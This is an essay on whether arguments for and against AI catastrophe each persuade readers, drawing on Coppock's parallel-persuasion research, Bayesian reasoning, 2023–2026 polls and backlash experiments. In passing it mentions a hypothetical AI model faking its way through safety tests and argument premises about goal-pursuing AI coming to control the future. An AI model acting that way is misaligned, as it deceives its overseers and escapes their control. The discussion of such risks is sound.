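# Do arguments for and against AI catastrophe both persuade, and do readers respond to what the arguments say?

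## What parallel persuasion is and what it leaves unexplained

Parallel persuasion occurs when people from groups that disagree read the same message and all move a little toward its side, by about the same amount. The groups remain roughly as far apart as they were before. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues from many randomized experiments that Americans usually respond to political arguments this way.

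Smaller studies suggest something similar for catastrophe arguments, which hold that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Readers tend to become slightly more worried after such an argument, and less worried when a rebuttal comes with it. It is unclear why. Readers may have weighed both texts and found some merit in each, or they may have leaned toward whatever text was in front of them and would have leaned just as far for one with no reasoning in it. The survey answers would look the same in both cases, though only in the first would readers have learned anything from what the texts say.

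### A sample argument and its rebuttal

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, published ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, each with a few selected counterarguments. One of the ten concerns "competent non-aligned agents". Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that people will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, that developers will make the systems highly competent anyway, and that competence will bring the power to achieve goals. Its conclusion is that AI systems will mainly control the future and will steer it in ways that are bad for humans in the long run.

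The rebuttal on the same list includes objections to several of these steps. It is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Power takes many forms, and greater competence may not outweigh all the others. The reasoning also seems to apply to human groups such as corporations, so anyone who accepts it needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

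It is harder than it seems to say how that last point should affect a reader's views. One commenter on the list replied that some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. Someone who reasons this way has understood the comparison, and may come away just as worried about AI as before and more worried about corporations.

### Messages, cues and measures

The two passages above are persuasive information, which Coppock defines as facts and arguments designed to move an attitude in a particular direction. A group cue is a message about which party or group holds a position, without any reason for holding it. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Coppock's claim of parallel movement covers only persuasive information.

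Real messages often combine a reason with a cue about who believes what. The last argument on the AI Impacts list is that the people best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at something like 0.4% to 5%. These estimates are a reason to worry if those people forecast well, though AI Impacts replies that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. Some readers will also take the estimates as a cue, because they show what these people believe.

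Coppock distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the parallel hypothesis. The strong form says a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock concedes that this is trivially easy to refute, because a large enough experiment will detect a difference such as Democrats moving three points and Republicans five. The weak form says only that there is no backlash, or backfire, which is movement away from the side a message argues for. The more interesting claim, between these two, is that the effects are similar enough for the difference to have little political importance. The effects are small, around five percentage points after an op-ed or a video advertisement.

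Studies of AI risk often measure p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or severe, lasting disempowerment. This can differ from how much the person worries about AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said that extinction because of AI was likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A message could therefore raise concern without changing p(doom), or the reverse.

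### Why a poll cannot show that an argument worked

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. At first sight, this trend seems to refute parallel persuasion, since it could mean that three years of catastrophe arguments persuaded liberals but not conservatives.

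Coppock, writing about older political trends, gives three reasons to distrust that kind of inference. First, nobody knows what the "message" was, because the news carries arguments and group cues together. Second, the groups may not have seen the same material. Liberals may have seen more catastrophe arguments than conservatives did. Third, most such polls interview different people each time. Some people who call themselves liberals in 2026 may not have done so in 2023, so the group's average could shift without anyone changing their mind.

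An experiment avoids these problems by assigning readings at random. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and flips a coin for each. Those who get heads form the treatment group, which reads the catastrophe argument, and the rest form the control group, which does not. With that many people, the two groups will be nearly alike in politics, age, prior worry and even traits the researcher didn't ask about. If average worry afterwards is 48 out of 100 in the treatment group and 43 in the control group, the estimated treatment effect is five points, with some sampling error. Comparing the same people before and after reading is weaker, because being asked a question twice may itself change the answer.

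But the treatment effect is an average. An effect of five points could mean that every reader moved by five, or that half moved by ten and the rest did not move. Nobody can observe the same person both having read the argument and not having read it, so researchers infer what they can by comparing averages within subgroups. Random assignment shows that the text caused the change, but not which feature of the text was responsible. It may have been the reasoning, the tone, or simply the fact that the text took a side.

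### Two kinds of symmetry

"Both sides persuade" may mean either of two things. Symmetry across readers holds when one message moves readers the same way even if they differ in prior opinion or party. Symmetry across messages holds when an argument and its rebuttal each move readers toward the position it supports, by similar amounts. The numbers below are invented and show changes in worry, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

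| Invented case | Argument, worried readers | Argument, unworried readers | Rebuttal, worried readers | Rebuttal, unworried readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry across readers only | +6 | +6 | −1 | −1 |
| Symmetry across messages only | +9 | +1 | −9 | −1 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | −5 | −5 |

If persuasion is symmetric only across readers, the argument persuades everyone and the rebuttal hardly anyone. If it is symmetric only across messages, the two texts are equally persuasive, but both persuade one kind of reader far more than the other.

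The political finding mainly concerns whether different readers respond similarly to the same argument. Coppock hypothesizes that a pro-immigration argument slightly raises support for immigration among both opponents and proponents, and that an anti-immigration argument lowers it among both. The hypothesis doesn't require the two arguments to be equally powerful. Finding out whether AI catastrophe arguments and their rebuttals cancel out therefore requires separate evidence that compares their effects.

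Whether either symmetry appears to hold also depends on the scale used to measure change. In Coppock's example, support for same-sex marriage rose 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans between 2001 and 2019. Relative to where each party started, however, support rose more among Republicans (76%) than among Democrats (65%). The problem is worse for p(doom) because many people give very low numbers. A reader who goes from 2% to 4% and a reader who goes from 40% to 42% have both moved two points, but the first has doubled their estimate, while the second has raised theirs by a twentieth.

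### Content tracking and direction following

Two explanations would fit an experiment whose results matched the bottom row of the table. One is content tracking, in which the size and direction of a reader's change depend on the argument's content and quality. The other is direction following, in which a reader moves toward the side a message supports, regardless of the quality or relevance of its content. A direction follower would move five points toward believing in catastrophe after any argument for it and five points back after any rebuttal. A content tracker would move by the same amounts if the argument and the rebuttal happened to be about equally good.

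Some of Coppock's remarks seem to favor direction following, but they damage content tracking less than they appear to. Coppock writes that people "are persuaded by false information and true information alike", and describes one op-ed that moved both Democrats and Republicans as short of strong evidence for its claims. But a reader who cannot check a claim, and has no particular reason to distrust it, ought to be moved by it if it would matter if true. Persuasion by falsehoods shows that readers are poor at detecting them, but readers may still be attending closely to what they say.

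An experiment that kept the side fixed and changed the content would separate the explanations. For example, it could test the argument about competent agents with and without the step about competence. Without that step, nothing explains how badly directed systems would come to control anything. If both versions raise worry by five points, the competence step made no difference, at least for those readers. If the full version raises worry by five points and the incomplete one by only one, readers were following the reasoning.

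A reader may do some of both. Three of the five points might come from reading any text that warns of danger, and the other two from the reasoning. Responding to the warning itself is not necessarily foolish. The fact that somebody thought a conclusion worth defending is a little evidence for it, unless the reader has reason to think that equally capable people would have defended the opposite just as readily.

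It is hard to decide which arguments are good enough to use as the strong ones in such a test. One commenter under the AI Impacts list found the selected counterarguments "consistently bad". Another, who was concerned about AI, thought that none of the ten arguments explained that concern very well. If informed readers disagree this much, a researcher cannot assume that an argument and a rebuttal that moved people equally should have had different effects. It is much easier to defend comparing an argument with a deliberately flawed version of it, or a true statement with a false one.

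### Public worry in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, polls showed that most Americans saw some danger in AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a mid-September Politico poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Neither question specified how this would happen. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many of the worried may not have had the argument about competent agents in mind. The gap between parties also depends on a question's wording. In a Pew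 survey reported in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, but in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Experiments fielded in 2024 recruited from a public less worried about AI than it was in 2023 or mid-2025. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The share had fallen to 36% around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' summary of YouGov's survey. YouGov (2025) reported that it then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The gap between YouGov's 36% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that concern doubled, because the two pollsters ask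 different questions and YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in online panel, a method Roser avoids because it can give badly biased results.

This change affects how the 2024 results apply now. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). Many people in a control group today would already have met some version of the catastrophe argument. Reading it again could then have almost no measured effect, even if the argument is very persuasive to someone who has never heard it. Readers who start near the top of a worry scale can fall much further than they can rise, which would make rebuttals look stronger than the arguments they answer, for reasons unrelated to quality. Group cues have also become harder to keep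 out of experiments. President Trump has publicly dismissed warnings about existential risk, so a 2024 finding that Democrats and Republicans responded similarly may not hold for readers who have since learned where their party's leaders stand.

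## Theory: how a rational reader would respond to arguments from both sides

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives one answer to how far an argument should move a reader. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and 40% is the same as odds of 2 to 3. The rule is then:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

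The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true as if it is false. A rational reader multiplies their odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose two readers agree that they would be 1.5 times as likely to see a catastrophe argument as good as the one they have just read if AI were going to cause a catastrophe as if it were not. The reader who starts at 10% (odds of 1/9) moves to 14.3% (odds of 1/6), and the reader who starts at 40% (odds of 2/3) moves to 50% (odds of 1). A rebuttal of equal strength divides the odds by 1.5.

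| Starting belief | After the argument alone | After the rebuttal alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 30.8% | 40% |

(The last column assumes that neither text gains or loses strength when the reader has seen the other.)

So a perfectly consistent reader can raise their estimate of the risk after reading the argument, even though they would have lowered it if they had read the rebuttal instead. This pattern alone doesn't show that the reader is gullible.

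Although all three readers multiplied their odds by the same amount, the argument adds one percentage point for the reader in the first row, about four for the second and ten for the third. If the readers at 10% and 40% had each moved up by five points instead, they would have treated the argument as having different strengths, with likelihood ratios of about 1.6 and 1.2. So when readers agree about how strong an argument is, Bayes' rule does not predict parallel persuasion in the literal sense of everyone moving by the same number of points. The discrepancy is slight between 30% and 70%, where the argument adds eight to ten points, but it matters much more for p(doom), because many answers are close to zero.

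### Why a reader should not expect to move one way

The case against treating such movement as rational begins before the reader has opened the text. If someone at 10% already knew that an essay would leave them at 14.3%, they should be at 14.3% now. More generally, let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and E the event that the essay turns out to be convincing. Then:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

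The left side is what the reader believes now. The right side is the average of what they might believe afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. This equality is called conservation of expected evidence. Someone at 10% who sees an 80% chance that the essay will move them up to 11% must also see a 20% chance that they will find it disappointing and drop to 6%. A coherent reader can expect to change their mind, but the changes they expect, weighted by probability, must average to zero.

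*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) proves a version of this for a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who understands how the sender chooses messages. The receiver's belief after hearing a message, averaged over the messages the sender might send, equals the belief beforehand, so if one message raises it, another must lower it. A second theorem shows that no message can persuade the receiver if the sender can say anything without penalty and only wants the receiver to act as if the news is good, even when it's bad. If some message worked, the sender would send it whether the news was good or bad, so hearing it would tell the receiver nothing and it wouldn't work.

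Since people do persuade each other, Little starts from this result and asks which of its assumptions to give up. Some messages may be easier to send when they are true. The two parties may want the same thing, or the receiver may be able to check what the sender says. The sender may have a reputation to protect, or may be able to commit in advance to not lying too often.

Now suppose a researcher flips a coin to decide whether a reader gets an essay headed "Why AI could end humanity" or one headed "Why AI will not end humanity". A reader who knows about the coin should stay at 10% after seeing the heading, because the coin flip has nothing to do with AI. Whichever heading they see, their possible beliefs after reading the essay should also average out at 10%. A reader who reliably ends up higher under the first heading and lower under the second is either incoherent or keeps misjudging how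 good the essays will be.

A single experiment, however large, can't show that readers are responding irrationally. If all 1,000 people in a treatment group read the same essay and it is better than they expected, they should all move toward its side. Movement toward the assigned side becomes suspicious only when it recurs across dozens of texts on both sides, because rational readers would then have to underestimate both sides repeatedly. That is fairly believable on a subject they have hardly thought about, which for many people in 2024 may have included AI catastrophe, but it is harder to believe about gun control.

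### When the arguer chooses the evidence

A writer who argues for one side picks evidence that supports it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. The box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, so the stamp is evidence of a diamond. But with enough signs to choose from, such an arguer could convince a naive buyer of anything.

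How a speaker chooses what to report can greatly change what a listener should conclude. For example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before looking, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads, a probability of 89%. If the speaker's policy is to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is only 6%, even though the listener has heard the same true sentence. Yudkowsky concludes that listeners should update on both what a sentence means and the fact that a speaker with a particular policy chose to say it.

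One commenter under the post turned this into a rule. A reader should estimate how good a case the arguer would probably have made if the evidence were evenly balanced, then raise their belief if the actual case is better and lower it if it is worse. The existence of a case is not evidence when the arguer could have produced one anyway. For example, a debating society can find a speaker for either side of almost any motion, so the fact that someone argues for one side reveals little about the motion.

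Yudkowsky added that a listener's belief should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener now knows that no more points are coming. So a reader could reasonably be more worried after the first three of ten arguments for AI catastrophe than after all ten.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, built a formal model of listeners who allow for a speaker's motives, and designed a game to test it. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge. A contestant who can see them may show the judge one stick, and gets a reward if the judge decides that the average length of the five is more than five inches. Suppose all lengths were equally likely and the contestant shows a six-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average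 about five inches, making the overall average about 5.2. If the contestant picked the longest, the other four are all shorter than six inches and should average about 3.5, making the overall average about 4. A judge who thinks the contestant picked the longest stick should therefore take the six-inch stick as evidence that the average is below five inches.

Under the model, weak evidence should backfire only with listeners who expect the speaker to show the strongest evidence available. In the experiment, only participants with that expectation reliably reacted this way. So a reader who becomes less worried after a weak argument for catastrophe may be reasoning fairly well, because they expected a stronger one. This is a different cause of backlash from the stubbornness that political scientists usually look for.

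Yudkowsky warns against treating a partisan's selectiveness as an all-purpose excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People who know a dispute well probably know their own side's best arguments, so an opponent's selective case gives them no reason to suspect that their own view has further support. They have to deal with the facts the opponent raised. Readers have the most reason to worry about selection when they are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side.

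### Whether hearing both sides solves the problem

Courts rely on two biased advocates to bring out what a single one would hide. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as having one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but less good when it has many. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. One party may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' interests, because such a decision-maker can infer what an omission means. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

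Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties provide information the decision-maker can verify, which limits how far their result applies to a reader who gets a catastrophe argument together with its rebuttal. The two writers want the reader to reach opposite conclusions, which looks encouraging, but nobody can check whether developers will work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare in the way a reader can check a blue stamp.

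Many of the arguments also contain hardly any new facts. The AI Impacts rebuttal that compares AI systems to corporations, for example, gives readers a different way to interpret what they already know about corporations. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyzes this kind of persuasion, in which the persuader supplies a likelihood function, a rule for how probable the evidence would be under each possibility. A reader who accepts the comparison may change how much weight they give to everything else they have read about AI. The single likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the worked example, though useful, is therefore a simplification.

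### Coppock on what happens inside the reader

Coppock takes up these questions in the seventh chapter of *Persuasion in Parallel*. In a draft from October 2019, he opens the chapter by admitting of the experiments, "I know whether, but I don't know how." An experimenter can decide who reads a text and record their answers afterwards, but can't directly set the likelihoods in Bayes' rule while keeping the text the same, because those likelihoods exist, if at all, only in readers' heads.

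In the chapter's main example, people who doubt climate change read a report that the earth is warming. They start out 1% confident that climate change is real. They think scientists can publish more or less what they like, so they put the chance of such a report at 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, so their confidence rises only from 1% to 1.01%. This update follows Bayes' rule exactly, even though the 98% estimate is unreasonable, because the rule takes such estimates as given.

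With different numbers, a Bayesian can change their belief by any amount in either direction. Suppose a news story reports that a new AI model passed all its safety tests. A reader who trusts the tests becomes less worried, while one who thinks that only a dangerously capable model could fake its way through all of them becomes more worried, and both can be following Bayes' rule. Freeborn (2026) argues more generally in *Change My View* that the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs further apart if they weigh it using different background assumptions.

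One way to make the theory testable is to assume that readers never consider evidence for a claim less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Such evidence could then never move anyone in the "wrong" direction, away from the claim. Coppock notes that clear backlash would refute only this restricted version, since Bayesians without the restriction could still show it, and that finding no backlash would not show that people are Bayesians. The draft concludes that if people do reason as Bayesians, similar responses across groups suggest that their likelihood functions are similar. Coppock later seems to have warmed somewhat to the theory. According to the political scientist John Sides, the published chapter ends by calling the Bayesian metaphor "correct enough to be useful".

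In the draft's conclusion, "similar" can only mean that readers agree on which side an argument supports and roughly how much it matters, not that their estimates change by the same number of points.

The chapter applies the same logic to motivated reasoning, the theory that people often reason toward conclusions they would like to reach. Its supporters point out that people rate evidence against their views as lower in quality. In Coppock's example, climate sceptics believe that only 5% of studies are good, and that a good study would find warming 1% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time. After reading a study that finds warming, they should put the chance that it is good at about 0.05%, compared with 51% if it had found no warming. Both verdicts follow from what they already believed, without any wish to reach them. So a reader who calls a catastrophe argument terrible may still have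 weighed it, and may even have moved a little toward its conclusion.

Bayes' rule also applies only to claims that can be true or false, and much of the political evidence concerns attitudes. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a published online discussion of the book, Little asked whether any rational benchmark exists for how attitudes should respond to information. Little called "how can we do Bayes' rule on an attitude?" the "pedantic" version of the question. A report on the cost of a border wall can make someone's belief about the cost more accurate, but it is much less clear how far the report should shift them from "somewhat oppose" toward "somewhat support".

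Bullock (2007) had already proposed treating an attitude as a probability distribution. A voter might give some probability to neither liking nor disliking a politician and more to liking the politician a little, and new information would redistribute those probabilities. This makes the arithmetic possible, but it doesn't settle what would make "like a little" the right answer, and without that the voter can't be right or wrong.

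The problem with the political studies is less of a problem for AI studies that ask for p(doom), because the catastrophe will either happen or not. AI studies that ask how worried people are have the same problem as the political studies.

### Refusing to be persuaded

A reader who finds every side convincing can also stop updating on arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system, and finding his case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, who were about as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He decided that finding an argument about ancient history convincing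 was no evidence that it was true, and accepted the professors' view.

Alexander gives a Bayesian justification for this in a parenthesis. If false arguments in some field sound exactly as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1 and the reader should keep their prior belief. Alexander intends the policy for fields that the reader knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and still trusts ordinary reasoning elsewhere.

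Alexander concedes the main objection, which is that if everybody followed the policy, nobody would discover that something everyone accepts is wrong. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky or even terrorists, but only they can find such errors and make the corrections respectable enough for others to consider.

The justification also depends on the likelihood ratio being exactly 1. If a reader finds 60% of true arguments in a field convincing and 50% of false ones, the ratio is 1.2, and a convincing argument should raise a 10% belief only slightly, to about 12%. Alexander could also defer to professors, but the experts on AI catastrophe are divided, so it is less obvious which belief a reader who can't judge the arguments should keep.

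A reader who applied the policy strictly would not change their mind after reading a catastrophe argument or its rebuttal. We would expect small changes of opinion both from readers who discount arguments heavily without ignoring them and from readers who agree slightly with whatever they read.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

When arguments on both sides persuade readers, the readers could be responding to what the arguments say (content tracking) or only to which side they support (direction following). Other observations could tell the two apart, but each has a complication that Bayes' rule helps to show.

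The most direct test is to give readers an essay headed as a warning about human extinction whose body is about the electricity that data centers use. A direction follower would move as far as after a real argument. A content tracker would barely move, though perhaps not by exactly zero, since readers who don't know about the coin may take the heading itself as slight evidence. The experiment would measure how much of the real argument's effect this essay reproduces. Diana Mutz raised a related worry in the discussion of Coppock's book, recalling older studies in which longer messages persuaded people more than shorter ones even when the extra text added nothing.

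Comparing a strong argument with a weak one for the same side can have three outcomes. If both move readers equally, that is evidence for direction following. If the strong one moves them further, they were responding to quality. If the weak one moves them away from the side it supports, they were probably also asking why the writer had nothing better, as in the game with the sticks. The researcher should therefore ask readers beforehand how good a case they expect, since the same weak text could raise the belief of someone who expected no case at all and lower the belief of someone who expected a strong one.

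Comparing the effects of true and false claims is only a partial test of whether readers respond to content. If true claims persuade more, readers must have responded to some difference between the two. Equal effects would not show that readers ignored the content, since they may have had no way to check it. To find out, researchers would need to ask whether readers believed the specific claims, which Mutz complains most survey experiments don't do.

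Showing people both sides together tests whether they respond to content only if one text is stronger than the other. With equally strong texts, a Bayesian who starts at 10% goes up and comes back down to 10%, and so does a direction follower who moves five points each way. After a strong argument and a weak rebuttal, a content tracker should finish closer to the argument's conclusion than they started, whereas a direction follower should finish near the start or lean toward whichever text came last.

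Some rebuttals allow a sharper version of this test because they only show that an argument is bad, without giving any reason to think its conclusion is false. One example is the AI Impacts reply that most forecasters have no proven skill. It should cancel some or all of the effect of an argument that relies on forecasters' estimates, and have no effect on someone who never relied on them. If it makes such a person less worried when they read it alone, or reduces worry just as much when a researcher attaches it to an argument that doesn't mention forecasters, the reader is probably responding to which side it supports rather than to what it says.

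Finally, researchers can look at which beliefs change. The argument about competent agents has four premises. A reader might give the first a probability of 80% and each of the others 50%, in each case supposing that the earlier ones are true, which makes their p(doom) 10%. An essay that only defends the third premise, that developers will make the systems highly competent anyway, might raise that premise from 50% to 70%, and p(doom) would then be 14%. A content tracker would move twenty points on a question about competence, four on p(doom), and not at all on whether AI will take people's jobs. A direction follower would shift toward worry on every question that allows a worried answer. Researchers who asked only about p(doom) could wrongly conclude that the essay had hardly affected the content tracker.

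## Randomized experiments on political arguments

Readers who respond to an argument's content and readers who follow only its direction should both move toward a good argument. For decades, many psychologists and political scientists doubted that people with strong opinions would move toward an opposing argument. They expected backlash, and their best-known evidence for it was an experiment on 48 students.

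### Why researchers expected backlash

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 undergraduates and picked 24 who clearly supported capital punishment and 24 who clearly opposed it. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock 2016) reports that each student then read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting the opposite. For each study, the student first read a card with the finding, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. At each stage the students rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how much their views had changed.

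Everyone read about the same two studies, but by the end supporters reported moving 1.5 points toward capital punishment and opponents reported moving 1.7 points away from it. The students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that social science would "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

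But when the students had seen only the findings, both groups reported shifting their views toward each one. The pro-deterrence card moved supporters up by 1.3 points and opponents up by 0.4, while the anti-deterrence card moved supporters down by 0.7 and opponents down by 0.9. The groups moved in different directions only after reading the methods and criticisms, which perhaps gave each side a reason to dismiss the study it disliked.

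The design has two weaknesses. Every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group that had read something else, and the students rated their own change, which people may not be able to do accurately. Coppock lists seven later replications by other researchers, all of which found biased assimilation. In five, people rated their own change and reported that their opinions had moved further apart, though in one of these they did so only on capital punishment and not on affirmative action. Five compared people's opinions before and after reading, and none of these found that opinions had moved further apart.

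The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported similar polarization in 2006. They let students choose which gun control arguments to read from four labeled sources, including the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns. The students' attitudes became more extreme, which Taber and Lodge took as evidence of motivated reasoning. But the students tended to choose arguments from the side they already favored, so they may simply have been persuaded by what they read. Coppock thinks this is a general problem, and that the case for backlash "rests on weak research designs".

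### Assigning the evidence at random

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the capital punishment experiment with the comparison groups the original lacked. They recruited 287 supporters and 395 opponents of capital punishment through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each person a pair of reports. Each report found that capital punishment reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that the data show no clear pattern. Participants then rated their current opinions on 7-point scales.

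Supporters and opponents of capital punishment both believed more strongly that it reduces crime, by about one point, after reading two favorable reports than after reading two unfavorable ones. The favorable reports also raised support for capital punishment itself, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects small errors in the published article.

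The participants who read one report from each side are the closest match to the students in the 1979 study. They finished about 0.3 points more convinced that capital punishment reduces crime than participants who read two inconclusive reports. The difference was almost the same among supporters and opponents of capital punishment, though it was statistically significant only among opponents. If mixed evidence polarized people, supporters and opponents would have moved in opposite directions.

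The old result reappeared, however, when these same participants rated their own change. Coppock's dissertation records that after seeing the findings, supporters reported moving 3.1 points toward capital punishment and opponents 3.1 points away from it. Lee Ross has defended this kind of question, arguing that it captures how people feel the evidence affected them. That may be so, but the feeling is evidently a poor guide to the evidence's actual effect, which is a reason to be wary of any study that asks readers whether an argument changed their minds.

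One of Guess and Coppock's two other experiments tested arguments about gun control on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. It began about ten days after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw either no graphs or graphs, presented as coming from an academic article, suggesting that gun control did or did not reduce deaths and assaults. The graphs barely changed an index of four specific policy preferences. Guess and Coppock also analyzed a simpler question about stricter gun laws, which they had not planned to do. On that question, the unfavorable graphs lowered support by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who favored such laws, and by a statistically insignificant 2 or 3 points among people who opposed them. Backlash theories predict that supporters would instead become more supportive.

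The other experiment showed videos about the minimum wage to 1,169 people on Mechanical Turk. Compared with seeing one video from each side, seeing two in favor of raising the minimum wage increased the hourly minimum that participants preferred by $0.60 among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Seeing two videos against raising it lowered the preferred minimum by $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters.

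Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the message, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock point out that this cannot prove backlash never happens, since a group's average opinion can move toward a message while a few members move away from it. Opinions on raising the minimum wage were more spread out in one of the groups that saw both sides than in a group that saw neutral videos. Backlash could explain this, but so could the videos moving some people much more than others.

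### Twenty-three experiments and a flat tax

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock combined these experiments with new studies, replications and reanalyses of other researchers' data, for a total of 23 survey experiments. The subjects include immigration, free trade, drone strikes, income inequality and the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded government surveillance. Coppock found no backlash in any of the experiments and calls it "rare to nonexistent". The typical effect of five percentage points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

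Other researchers have found much the same with factual corrections. Coppock cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections of misinformation and found no backlash. Earlier, Wood and Porter tested 36 versions of a design that had once seemed to produce backlash, and found it in one. Guess and Coppock suggest that belief in backlash may have lasted so long because positive findings attracted more attention, since an experiment can clearly show that backlash occurred but can never show that it didn't.

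Coppock's main illustration is the op-ed he faults for lacking strong evidence, "Blow Up the Tax Code and Start Over", by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican then running for president. In about 1,000 words, Paul proposes a flat income tax of 14.5%, mainly on grounds of fairness. He promises to close loopholes in answer to the objection that the tax would favor the rich, and to balance the budget in answer to the objection that it would create huge deficits.

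The treatment group read the op-ed and the control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor). Coppock's analysis covers 860 people on Mechanical Turk and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers.

| Readers | Effect of the op-ed, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans online | 1.13 | 0.74 to 1.52 |
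| Democrats online | 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.83 |
| Republican professionals | 0.52 | 0.03 to 1.01 |
| Democratic professionals | 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

All four groups moved toward Paul's position, although the last effect is small enough that it could be due to chance. This supports the weak form of the parallel hypothesis, which is that there is no backlash. The strong form, which is that the effects are identical, does not hold online, where the effects on Republicans and Democrats differ by 0.59 points, more than twice the standard error of that difference (0.25).

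### Whether a twofold difference is parallel

In Coppock and colleagues' 2023 discussion of the book, John Sides asked whether cases like this one, where a message moves one party two or three times as far as the other, show persuasion in parallel or motivated reasoning holding one party back. He added that it matters which party moves further. The parties come closer together if the one that started out less favorable moves more, but a message that persuades both still drives them apart if that party moves less.

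Among online readers, Republicans in the control group favored a flat tax by over a point more than Democrats did, and Paul's op-ed widened that gap by more than half a point. Among professionals, the parties started about 2.5 points apart. The op-ed may have added 0.2 points, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of 0.4 to an increase of 0.9.

Coppock replies that a survey records only which of seven boxes a person ticks, and that people may need to change their minds by different amounts to move from one box to the next. Two readers could become more favorable to a flat tax by the same amount, but only one of them might move to the next box. This is possible, but a defender of parallel persuasion could use the same argument to explain away almost any unequal result.

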